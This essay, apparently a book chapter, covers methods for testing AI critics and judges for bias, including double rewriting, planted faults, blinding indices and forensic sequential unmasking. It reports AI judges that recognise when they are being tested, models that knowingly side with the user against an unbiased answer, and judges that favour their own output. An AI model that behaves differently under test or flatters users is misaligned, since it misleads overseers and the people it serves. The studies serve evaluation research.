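In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how single features of a text, such as length or a positive tone, affect the scores that reward models give it. Developers use these scores to train other models to produce high-scoring answers. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each text to change only one feature, but it also corrected typos. If the reward model then preferred the new version, the reason could be either the changed feature or the corrected typos.

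Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The first rewrite changes the feature, the second changes it back, and the comparison is between the two rewrites. Both have had their spelling corrected, so the correction cancels out. If Re(y, 0) is text y rewritten without the feature and R is the score, the effect for a text that originally has the feature is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If a text lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Averaging over many texts gives the estimated effect.

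To check the method, the researchers needed a feature whose true effect they knew, so they chose whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no errors, scored −5.6. A tester who compared those two would conclude that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across the whole set, as the researchers added more errors, double rewriting still gave estimates near zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from a plain comparison of group averages became increasingly wrong.

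For several leading reward models, comparing averages suggested a much stronger preference for long answers than double rewriting did, possibly because the long answers in the data were also better in other ways.

The unwanted changes cancel only if the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The physicist's paper probably breaks the first condition, because rewriting it in fluent English may make the argument clearer and rewriting it in clumsy English may make it harder to follow. The errors also cancel only on average over many texts, so the method suits estimating a signed shift, not the absolute shift.

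Human readers can check whether the rewrites are equally good. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three people compared each of 250 pairs on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. All the average ratings were within 0.06 of 3, and they passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.30. This check is worth doing whenever a test depends on rewritten prose, because a critic should prefer the better of two versions.

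### Planted faults

A test of invariance needs a companion test of sensitivity, which measures how strongly the critic responds to real differences in quality. Without the second test, a useless critic that gives every story a 3 would get a perfect result, because its score never changes with the author's name, the earlier score or anything else.

Zhang and Yang found a real example of a nearly constant critic when they tested an update of the model Mistral-Small. The new version gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and it could still list more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so an author who read only the comments would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The same version still distinguished good work from bad in code reviews, so a critic's sensitivity has to be tested on the kind of work it will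 judge.

The simplest method is to plant faults in copies of good work and see whether the verdict changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the language model Mistral-7B wrote two answers for each of 493 health conversations, one meant to meet a given criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs.

As with names, the change in the critic's feedback should be compared with the change after a harmless edit. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, took 133 papers and made 391 copies with broken reasoning, for instance a conclusion that went beyond the results. Another 540 copies had only superficial changes, such as British instead of American spelling. None of the automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to the broken reasoning than to the superficial changes. To check the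 test itself, the researchers added a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and the test easily detected the difference. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now old.

Newer systems catch more planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed, so planted faults should include omissions as well as mistakes. Systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors, but Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were wrong. A tester can get some idea of this by running the critic on the clean copy too.

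Comments and scores also need separate tests, because a critic can notice a fault without letting it affect the score. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. Three Claude models quoted at least one of the wrong numbers in more than 90% of reviews, but lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the models, that drop was smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, didn't lower its score even when the researchers removed the experiments and every table.

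It helps to report the effect of changing the author's name on the same scale as the effect of ruining the ending. Suppose changing the name moves two critics' scores by 0.1 each. If ruining the ending moves the first critic's score by 1.5, the name has little influence by comparison. If it moves the second critic's score by only 0.1, the name has as much influence as the ending, though both critics would pass the same invariance test.

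Planted effects can also show whether a test for bias would detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a disparity of 0.48 positions when the true disparity was 0.50, but couldn't distinguish a disparity of 0.10 from zero.

### Critics that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a critic behaves the same way in a test as with real users. Current models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave records of tests and of real use to 12 models and asked which was which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

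This shows that the models can recognise a test when asked, but not that they act on that recognition. Vohra and Ravikiran did, however, find an obvious test that couldn't reveal a preference. They asked models to rank four candidates who were identical except for names that suggested different races, and the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in an open question what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They may have ranked the candidates equal because they recognised the test. But they also did so when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie may just have been the sensible answer to otherwise identical applications.

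The researchers therefore disguised the test. They gave the four candidates applications of different quality and rotated the names across many rankings, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. Only 2% of the models' answers to the open question now described the task as a fairness test. In a multiple-choice question, the models chose that description 70% of the time, but they also chose it for 74% of rankings with no racial contrast, so the question itself seems to have suggested the answer.

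A critic that scores one story at a time is easier to test without its noticing, because it never sees both versions of a story. Testers can change the byline on real submissions and send them through the normal software among ordinary requests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that matching the deployment software and using more computation on the test scenarios made tests substantially closer to real use. To find out whether recognizing a test changes a particular critic's scores, testers can run the same pairs once in an obvious test and once in a disguised one. If the byline affects the score only in the disguised test, that result is the more reliable of the two.

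## Removing the information and checking that it is gone

If a disguised test shows that the byline changes a critic's scores, the developer can tell the critic to ignore the byline, give it a cleaned copy of the text later in the same conversation, or send the cleaned copy to a new conversation that never contained the byline. Christian and Mazor compared all three methods using GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Both models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between the methods.

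### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

The researchers used 65 decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters, and "yes" was always the favourable answer. Each decision came in nine versions. Eight covered every combination of two genders and four races, and the ninth mentioned neither gender nor race and called the person "they". The answer to the ninth version was the blind baseline.

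To measure how strongly each model leaned towards "yes", the researchers used logits, which are the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

A 50% chance of "yes" is 0 logits, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. Adding race and gender moved Qwen's answers up or down by 1.34 logits on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 79% or 21%. The table shows how far the answers were from the blind baseline under each method.

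| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about race or gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only the redacted version (same conversation) | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every method in the table made the distance larger. Yet the instructions partly reduced the average bias between groups, and redaction within the conversation left no significant group bias. Both can happen because an instruction can move everyone's answers together. Suppose a model's blind answer to a loan application is −1, and that it gives −1.5 for a man and −0.5 for a woman. If an instruction moves both to +2, the gap disappears, but both are now 3 logits from the blind answer and the model approves a loan it would have refused. Something like this happened to Qwen, which became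 much readier to say "yes" when told to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender.

An instruction can also reverse a bias. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits. When instructed to answer as if it hadn't been given the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

Some of the extra distance may come from the added wording alone. Even so, a critic that ignores the byline but scores every story half a point higher has not reproduced its blind score.

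To test redaction within the same conversation, the researchers wrote a correct redacted version themselves and presented it as the model's own work. They then asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. The model failed because it could not ignore the original, which was still in the conversation, and not because the redaction was careless.

### Asking a blinded copy

A new conversation solves this problem because the model never receives the fact. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself and observed whether the model used it well.

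Even when told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool only 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 24%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its prompts to the fresh copy, but 33% of those prompts revealed the gender through a pronoun such as "she". Qwen's prompts did this 78% of the time, and sometimes stated the race or gender outright. Some prompts left out the question, as if the fresh copy could see the earlier conversation.

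The researchers therefore redacted the information themselves and gave each model the answer from its blinded copy. This worked best. Both models usually adopted that answer, their final answers were closer to the baseline than with no intervention, and they no longer showed a significant bias for or against any group.

Instructions worked less well when the biasing fact was the user's own stake. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, for example between roommates who disagree about when to wash the dishes, and included both sides' accounts in full. Only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Labelling a position as the user's moved GPT-4.1 towards it by 9.34 logits and Qwen by 16.10. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 whatever the instruction. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side,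 with a shift of −5.94. A critic given the same instruction might mark a story down because the user wrote it.

For the blinded copies, the researchers renamed the parties with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The models followed the copy's answer more often when it favoured the user:

| Model | Copy sided with the user | Copy sided against the user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 89% |
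| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 76% |

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they overruled an unbiased answer they had seen. But this could also have happened without intent, since the label "my side" was still in the conversation and could have kept affecting the answer. Either way, a developer can avoid the problem by using the blinded copy's score without asking a model that knows who the user is to approve it.

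The developer also has to make sure that a new conversation carries over no information about the user. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that the memories some services store about a user can leave traces in a model's output even when the model doesn't repeat them. In an early run reported in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked a coding tool who wrote a text, and it quoted the account holder's email address. The account holder had written the text, but the tool had access to the address as well as the prose.

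### What anonymised papers still reveal

Removing a name doesn't always hide the author, a problem called leakage. *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals* (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016) describes older studies in which blinding succeeded between 53% and 79% of the time. At six psychology journals, 35.6% of reviewers correctly named an author. The figure was 25.7% after excluding cases where someone had left in a title page, an acknowledgement or a phrase such as "in our earlier work". More careful redaction would have helped, but most of the correct guesses didn't depend on such slips.

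In 2016, three computer science conferences asked reviewers to guess who had written the anonymised papers. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) found that 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who did guess named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Because every paper had at least three reviewers, the share of papers with at least one correct guess was higher, at 25%, 50% and 44% for the three conferences. Self-described experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were not clearly more accurate.

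One conference asked what the guesses were based on. The paper's topic, which an author can't remove, came up 75 times. References to earlier work, data or code came up 31 times, and an author can remove some of these, such as a link to their code.

At one of the other conferences, reviewers accepted 7% of the papers for which nobody guessed an author, 22% of those with a correct guess and 25% of those where every guess was wrong. If reviewers had accepted papers because they recognised a famous author, the papers with only wrong guesses should have done worse than those with a correct guess, unless the wrong guesses were also famous names. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more willing to attribute a paper to someone they knew when they thought it was good. Blinding can't prevent a judge from imagining an author, which could influence the score as much as knowing the real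 one.

### What language models recognise

Current models are much better than most reviewers at identifying who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

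How well a model can recognize an author from the text alone depends heavily on how much of that author's writing it has seen. In a test on stories published after its training data ended, Fable 5.2 named the author for 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, 50% by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 15 by writers with more than a million. Removing the name is probably enough for most people who send a critic their first story, but probably not for a well-known novelist.

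A developer can estimate beforehand how likely a model is to recognize a writer's work by asking it how well it knows the writer. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, but under 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know at all. The developer should ask in a separate conversation, because the question contains the name that the critic isn't supposed to see.

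Technical work can reveal its author through its subject as well as its style. The researchers asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on the problem addressed in each of 34 recent papers on language processing. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when it saw five keywords, and 53% of the time when it saw the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right 76% of the time.

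Models can also tell which company's AI wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts by models from eight other companies. So a critic may recognise the writing of its own model family without any label.

All these models were asked to identify the author. A critic asked only for a score may never try to, and recognising the author may not change its score. The evidence on whether critics favour their own writing is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own output more when they recognised it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers 1.22 places higher on average than other judges did, and explicit knowledge of who had written the answers did not explain this. *A Shared Taste for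 Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a preference for AI writing but had no detectable extra preference for their own.

### A guess index

To check whether redaction worked, ask the judge to guess what you removed. Researchers who run clinical trials do this with patients and doctors, and Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare several ways to score the guesses. One of them suits a choice between two options, such as whether a person or an AI wrote a story:

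index = (right − wrong) / all answers

Suppose a critic gives 100 answers, of which 45 are right, 15 are wrong and 40 are "don't know". The index is (45 − 15) / 100 = 0.30. A critic who guesses at random between two equally likely options scores about 0, and one who is always right scores 1. Rough cutoffs for acceptable blinding are 0.2 or, less strictly, 0.3, so this result is borderline at best. With only 100 answers, the 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.44, so the developer needs more answers to be sure.

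In one trial, cardiologists guessed whether AI or a human technician had made the initial reading of a heart scan. They could hardly tell the two apart. The blinding index, which is 0 when guesses are no better than chance, was 0.07 for the AI readings and 0.09 for the human ones.

*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) points out that "don't know" answers can hide a leak. A judge who gives 15 right answers, no wrong ones and 85 "don't knows" has an index of 0.15, which passes even the strict cutoff, although every guess was correct. How often people choose "don't know" also depends on how the question is asked. At two sites of the same trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose it. The paper recommends removing the option and making everyone guess.

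The other weakness appears when judges prefer one answer whatever the truth is. In an acupuncture trial, 33 of 44 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 0.50 and looks like a serious leak. But 36 of the 45 patients who received a sham treatment also guessed that it was real. Petroff and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

33/44 − 36/45 = 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05

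The guesses contained almost no information about the treatment. A critic that calls every story AI-generated would likewise get a perfect index on AI stories, so the test needs both AI-generated and human-written stories.

With more than two candidates, 0 no longer corresponds to chance. Someone who guesses at random among *k* equally likely authors is right 1/*k* of the time, so with five authors the index would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The usual correction for multiple-choice tests puts chance back at 0:

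corrected index = (right − wrong / (*k* − 1)) / all answers

Gloire and Mitra (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*. They showed people and models a paper's title and abstract with five possible authors, four of them other experts in the field. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42% of the time, which gives a corrected index of about 0.28. Twenty graduate researchers did so 11% of the time, for an index of −0.11. That is worse than random guessing, so something about the task may have misled them, and the result probably understates what reviewers can do.

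The choice of candidates strongly affects the result. Gloire and Mitra also had the model narrow the five authors to a shortlist that held at least half of its confidence. The shortlist included the true author 84% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields, but 62% or 51% when they were experts on similar topics, depending on how the researchers found them. A developer who tests a crime story should therefore offer the names of other crime writers. Otherwise the critic can pick out the author by recognising the genre, which it is supposed to know.

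The guessing should happen in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't draw the critic's attention to authorship during scoring. A low index doesn't prove that the text is anonymous. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models shown one piece of code at a time judged whether it was their own with at most 58% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A simple program trained for the task could still distinguish GPT-5's code from other models' code with 93% to 96% accuracy. The code therefore still contained clues to its author, and a different critic might respond to them.

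### Disguising the style

If the writing style reveals the author, the developer can try to change the style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on models that judged their own answers to questions about long texts. Each question had one correct option, so the researchers could look at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and another model's was right. In these cases, judges were more likely to choose the wrong answer if they recognised it as their own.

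The researchers then had another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges somewhat better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Mistral-Small, for example, chose the correct answer in 33.5% of these cases, up from 26.8%. Thirty human raters compared 500 answers with their edited versions and found no difference in quality, so the judges weren't simply reacting to worse writing. Overall accuracy, which includes cases where the judge's own answer was right, rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.

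When a more thorough disguise was tried, with each judge paraphrasing the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style, the judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured them more. With the difference in style gone, they apparently chose the answer they agreed with. Paraphrasing can't remove this kind of self-preference without changing what the answer says.

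Rewriting causes another problem when style is part of what the critic is judging. Swapping two words for synonyms hardly matters in an explanation of a multiple-choice answer, but it can ruin a line of poetry. If a machine paraphrases a whole short story, the critic scores the machine's sentences instead of the author's. The paraphrase may also fail to hide who wrote the story. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite stories to make their authors harder to identify, the share it could still attribute fell only from 18.6% to 15.8%. On confidential peer reviews, the same method cut the success rate from about 41% to 15%.

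Rewriting technical work can be worthwhile if the question is whether the argument holds. Mahbub and Feng also restyled computer code without changing its output, which generally made judges more accurate about their own faulty programs, though the samples were small. But a critic judging the code's readability needs the original.

For fiction, it is better to leave the prose alone and choose the critic carefully. Mahbub and Feng recommend against having a model judge its own output, and suggest a majority vote among several models. Developers with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress self-preference directly. *Breaking the Mirror* reports that this worked in up to 97% of cases but made legitimate judgements unstable.

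### A redaction checklist for the short story

The short story from the beginning came with the author's name, the note "I wrote this" and an earlier score of 2.5 out of 5. To get a blind score for it:

1. Decide what the critic needs to know, such as the genre, the intended audience and any word limit, and put this in a short brief.
2. Copy the text of the story into a new file with a neutral name. This is safer than deleting things from the old file, which may contain comments, tracked changes and the author's name in its properties.
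3. Search the text for the author's name, pen name and initials. Check the headers, the dedication, the biography and any mention of the author's other work.
4. Leave the characters' names and pronouns as they are. A pronoun in a loan application reveals the applicant's gender, but in a story it usually refers to a character, and changing it would alter the work. If the narrator has the author's name, use another name throughout.
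5. Replace "I wrote this" with a neutral request, such as "Assess this story". Phrases like "my draft" and "be gentle" also reveal the user's stake.
6. Remove the 2.5 and anything that hints at it, including the first reader's comments, the attempt number and the word "revised". Don't leave a note such as "score removed", since even a hint of an earlier verdict may affect the new one.
7. Compare the new file with the original, preferably with a program, to check that nothing else has changed.
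8. Send the file and the brief to a new conversation with memory, personalisation and web search switched off. If the story is online, a search could reveal the author.
9. In another new conversation, ask the critic to choose between the author and a similar writer, and do the same for other stories so that there are enough answers for an index. If the critic recognises the author, try one that knows the author's work less well, or tell whoever uses the score that it wasn't fully blind.

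## Revealing context in stages

A developer can permanently withhold an author's name from a judge, but the judge needs some other biasing facts to finish the job. Fingerprint examiners, for example, can't tell whether a suspect left a print at a crime scene without looking at the suspect's own print, and once they have looked, they may start to see its features in the print from the scene. Forensic scientists have therefore developed procedures that control when an examiner learns each fact.

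### The Mayfield error

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon. An official review concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, had contributed to the error.

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, describe several weak points in the FBI's process. A computer search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar to the one from the scene, and the rankings such searches produce can sway examiners. The examiners then compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone. The official review found that this had probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which the suspect's print guides what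 an examiner sees in the print from the scene. The colleagues who verified the match also knew what the first examiner had concluded.

### Linear sequential unmasking

To prevent circular reasoning, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene (the trace) without seeing the suspect's print.
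2. The examiner records its features and how confident they are in each one.
3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first record only within set limits, and documents every change.

An older version of the procedure allowed any number of changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes a biased change easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They didn't want to forbid changes either, because the suspect's print can alert an examiner to a real oversight. They suggested three limits: a cap on the number of changes, a rule that examiners may add features but not delete them, or restrictions based on the examiner's recorded confidence in each feature. Under the confidence rule, examiners could easily revise features they had marked as doubtful, but the laboratory could either prohibit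 changes to features marked as certain or require a colleague to review them blind.

Examiners can also use the confidence ratings as an early warning. If one examiner marks many features of a trace as doubtful, several can analyse it independently and agree on a description before any of them sees the suspect's print.

### Which facts come first

The original procedure suited comparisons, such as those of fingerprints or handwriting. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version for expert decisions of any kind. It orders facts by three criteria:

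- **Biasing power** is how strongly a fact pushes the judge towards a particular conclusion.
- **Objectivity** is how little room a fact leaves for different interpretations.
- **Relevance** is how essential a fact is to the task.

The judge starts with the facts that are least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. They reversed two of the scales, so a low rating is always better. These are some of their suggested ratings for fingerprint work:

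| Fact | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranking from a database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A fingerprint examiner needs the suspect's print but should see it late in the analysis, and never needs to know about a confession. Because a database search ranks candidate prints, Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a coworker run the search and shuffle the results. The examiner would compare all the candidates before seeing the ranking, and would then have to justify any change of mind.

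Someone has to see all the information to decide what examiners need. *How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019), from the American forensic research centre CSAFE, describes a model in which case managers do this and give examiners only what each analysis requires. Many laboratories could benefit from a case manager, since fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time, according to Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025).

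A case manager can also withhold the wrong fact. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor*, discuss the pathologist who, to avoid bias, declined to watch the video of George Floyd's arrest before examining his body. They argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for an autopsy. To find the facts that do cause bias, they suggest imagining the same events with the identities of victim and assailant changed. A pathologist can only imagine the other version in this counterfactual pair, but the developer of an AI critic can run both versions and measure a fact's biasing power instead of guessing a rating.

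The three criteria can also conflict. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case. The case file contained a video of the child's interview, a transcript of it and a statement by the suspect. Nineteen said they would read the transcript, watch the video and then read the suspect's statement, while sixteen would start with the video and then read the transcript. Those who preferred to start with the video considered it the most accurate record. Others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. Both may be right, and the criteria don't specify whether objectivity or low biasing power should come first.

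### A test of delaying irrelevant facts

Oberlader and Verschuere tested whether people resist irrelevant facts better if they learn them later. The 308 participants were lay people, most of whom had never assessed an offender's risk. They watched a 90-second video about a checklist that predicts whether a sex offender will offend again, then applied four of its six items to a fictional man serving four years for raping a colleague. Those four items depended only on his age at release and his criminal record. After the participants filled in the checklist, the researchers told everyone that the correct result was a below-average risk, with a 12% chance of another violent offence within five years.

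One group received only the facts the checklist required. Another also learned from the start about morally repugnant behaviour, such as a lack of empathy for the victim. The rest learned this only after they had used the checklist and seen the correct result. Everyone then said whether they would put the man's risk at, above or below that result. The last column shows how far they departed from it, where 1 means not at all and 3 means strongly.

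| Facts received | Participants | Departed from the checklist | Average departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 106 | 48% | 1.58 |
| All facts from the start | 99 | 76% | 1.82 |
| Irrelevant facts after the checklist | 103 | 72% | 1.85 |

At least 95% of the departures in each group were upward. The researchers used Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they checked whether they could stop collecting data, the Bayes factors were 22.8 in favour of a biasing effect and 6.45 in favour of no benefit from the delay. In the final sample, they were 21.5 and 7.6.

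The evidence that the delay doesn't help is weaker than the evidence for bias. Excluding the quarter of participants who misapplied the checklist lowers the factor in favour of no benefit to 2.75, which is little evidence either way. If the delay does help, the full data suggest a benefit between almost nothing and 0.29 standard deviations, compared with a biasing effect of about 0.40.

The participants' reasons suggest why the delay did so little. Of the people who explained why they had raised the man's risk, 56 of 70 in the group that knew everything from the start cited the irrelevant facts, as did 53 of 70 in the group that learned them later. The delay kept those facts from affecting the checklist, but participants were still free to depart from its result. Oberlader and Verschuere suggest that clear rules about when and how far to depart from the result could make the delay more effective.

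Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who had worked on the expanded procedure, published a critical commentary. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, respond to three objections:

- The procedure would exclude irrelevant facts altogether, not delay them. Oberlader and Verschuere answer that forensic psychologists often have no clear rule about what is relevant. German law also requires them to assess the individual case.
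- Real experts don't learn the correct score, as the participants did. The researchers gave it to everyone so that all three groups would start from the same figure.
- The experiment couldn't show how a person's judgement changed as facts arrived. The researchers accept this, and suggest that future participants think aloud.

They also want tests with experts instead of lay people, and tests of the rest of the procedure, such as documenting each change. Their experiment is therefore evidence that a delay achieves little by itself, but it doesn't show what a delay would achieve when combined with a fixed record and limits on revision.

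### How bias passes from one stage to the next

Several people usually handle a criminal case, and they are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. Dror argues that this works only if they are independent, and describes two ways it fails. In a bias cascade, the same biasing fact reaches one stage after another, as when the police tell both the crime scene investigator and the pathologist that a death was a homicide. In a bias snowball, each stage adds to the biasing information passed to the next, as when a DNA examiner learns that a witness identified the suspect, and the fingerprint examiner then learns about both the witness and the DNA result.

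A bias snowball also makes courts count the same evidence twice. Jurors hear a witness, then hear a DNA expert whose conclusion that witness influenced. In 2024, an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second examiner had verified a firearms result, because the second examiner had known the first one's conclusion. Dror's account rests on examples and doesn't measure how much the bias grows.

A chain of AI critics could have the same problem. Suppose that three critics score a story in turn and that a famous name raises each one's score by 0.3 points. Each also sees the previous score and moves by 0.27 for each extra point in it, as GPT-4.1 did with one summary. The shifts would be

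- 0.3 for the first critic
- 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.3 ≈ 0.38 for the next
- 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.38 ≈ 0.40 for the last

In a longer chain, the shift would level off at 0.3 / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.41. If only the first critic saw the name, the shift would shrink from 0.3 to 0.08 and then 0.02. So under these assumptions, hiding the name from later critics matters more than hiding the earlier score. But written comments might carry more of the bias forward than a score alone.

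Dror's remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person receives only the information their task requires. For example, an investigator who collected prints at a crime scene shouldn't compare them in the laboratory. In a chain of critics, each can likewise receive the original text instead of the previous critic's summary.

### A two-pass critic for the short story

A developer could adapt these procedures for the short story. The design below is an inference from forensic practice and the experiments on blinding and anchoring, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

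An ordinary program acts as the case manager and never passes on the author's name, the note "I wrote this" or the earlier score of 2.5. A language model is riskier in this role because GPT-4.1 often revealed a person's gender when it wrote prompts for its own blinded copy.

1. The program sends only the text to a new conversation. The critic lists the story's faults, quotes the passage behind each one, rates its severity and its own confidence, and gives a score.
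2. The program saves all this in a log that no later critic can edit.
3. Another new conversation receives the text, the list of faults, the intended audience and the story's purpose, but not the ratings or the score. The critic rates each fault, adds any that the first pass missed, and names any new fact that affected a rating. It then gives its own score.
4. Only after that does the critic learn the revision history, which may change its advice but not its score.
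5. The program compares the two sets of ratings. It restores the blind rating wherever the critic gave no reason for a change, and sends changes to confident findings to another critic.

The redaction checklist put the audience in the first brief because that critic read the story only once. Here the audience can wait, and the log then shows how much it mattered. Suppose that the story is for twelve-year-olds and that the author wants the narrator to be lying in the first scene. The results might look like this:

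| Fault | Blind pass | Second pass | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator contradicts herself | Serious, confident | Minor | She is meant to be lying, though the first hint comes late |
| Opening is slow | Minor, unsure | Serious | Twelve-year-olds may stop reading |
| Ending is abrupt | Serious, confident | Serious | None |
| Fourteen typing errors | Minor, confident | Minor | None |

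The critic was confident about the contradiction on the first pass, so the later change in its rating needs a check. The program gives another critic the text, the fault and the author's intention, but neither earlier rating, and asks how serious the fault is. A rule against deleting faults would work badly, because the right context can show that an apparent fault is a deliberate effect.

A critic's stated reason for changing its rating may not be the real one. In the experiment with Queneau's passages, models gave different reasons for their choices when the labels changed. To check the reason, an auditor can repeat the second pass with the author's intention left out. If the critic still calls the contradiction minor, the intention didn't cause the change. The auditor should also repeat the pass with no new facts, since a critic may rate the faults differently just because it has received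 a list of them.

### When the first verdict anchors the second

A blind verdict can itself become an anchor. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, use the term "evaluation bias" for bias that comes from making a judgement rather than only seeing information. Otgaar and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors who gave a tentative verdict tended to stay with it in their final one. Some of that consistency is natural, since the same person was judging the same case. The participants in the risk experiment, by contrast, departed too readily from a sound result. A two-pass critic could hold too firmly to its blind verdict or abandon a sound one too readily.

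This is why the second pass receives findings that it can check against the text, but not the first score or the severity ratings. Those stay in the log, because a rating of "serious" would influence the second pass much as a low score would.

The list of faults can still steer the second pass, particularly if it is long and mentions no strengths. To measure this, the developer can give the text, audience and purpose to a fresh critic that never sees the list. Suppose the average scores over many readings are 3.2 for the blind pass, 3.4 for the second pass and 3.8 for the fresh critic. The context alone raised the score by 0.6, but with the list it rose by only 0.2. The 0.4 difference could be anchoring, or the list may have included real faults that the fresh critic overlooked. To find out which, the developer can check whether the listed faults that the fresh critic didn't mention are really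 in the text.

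## Training a critic to ignore what it can see

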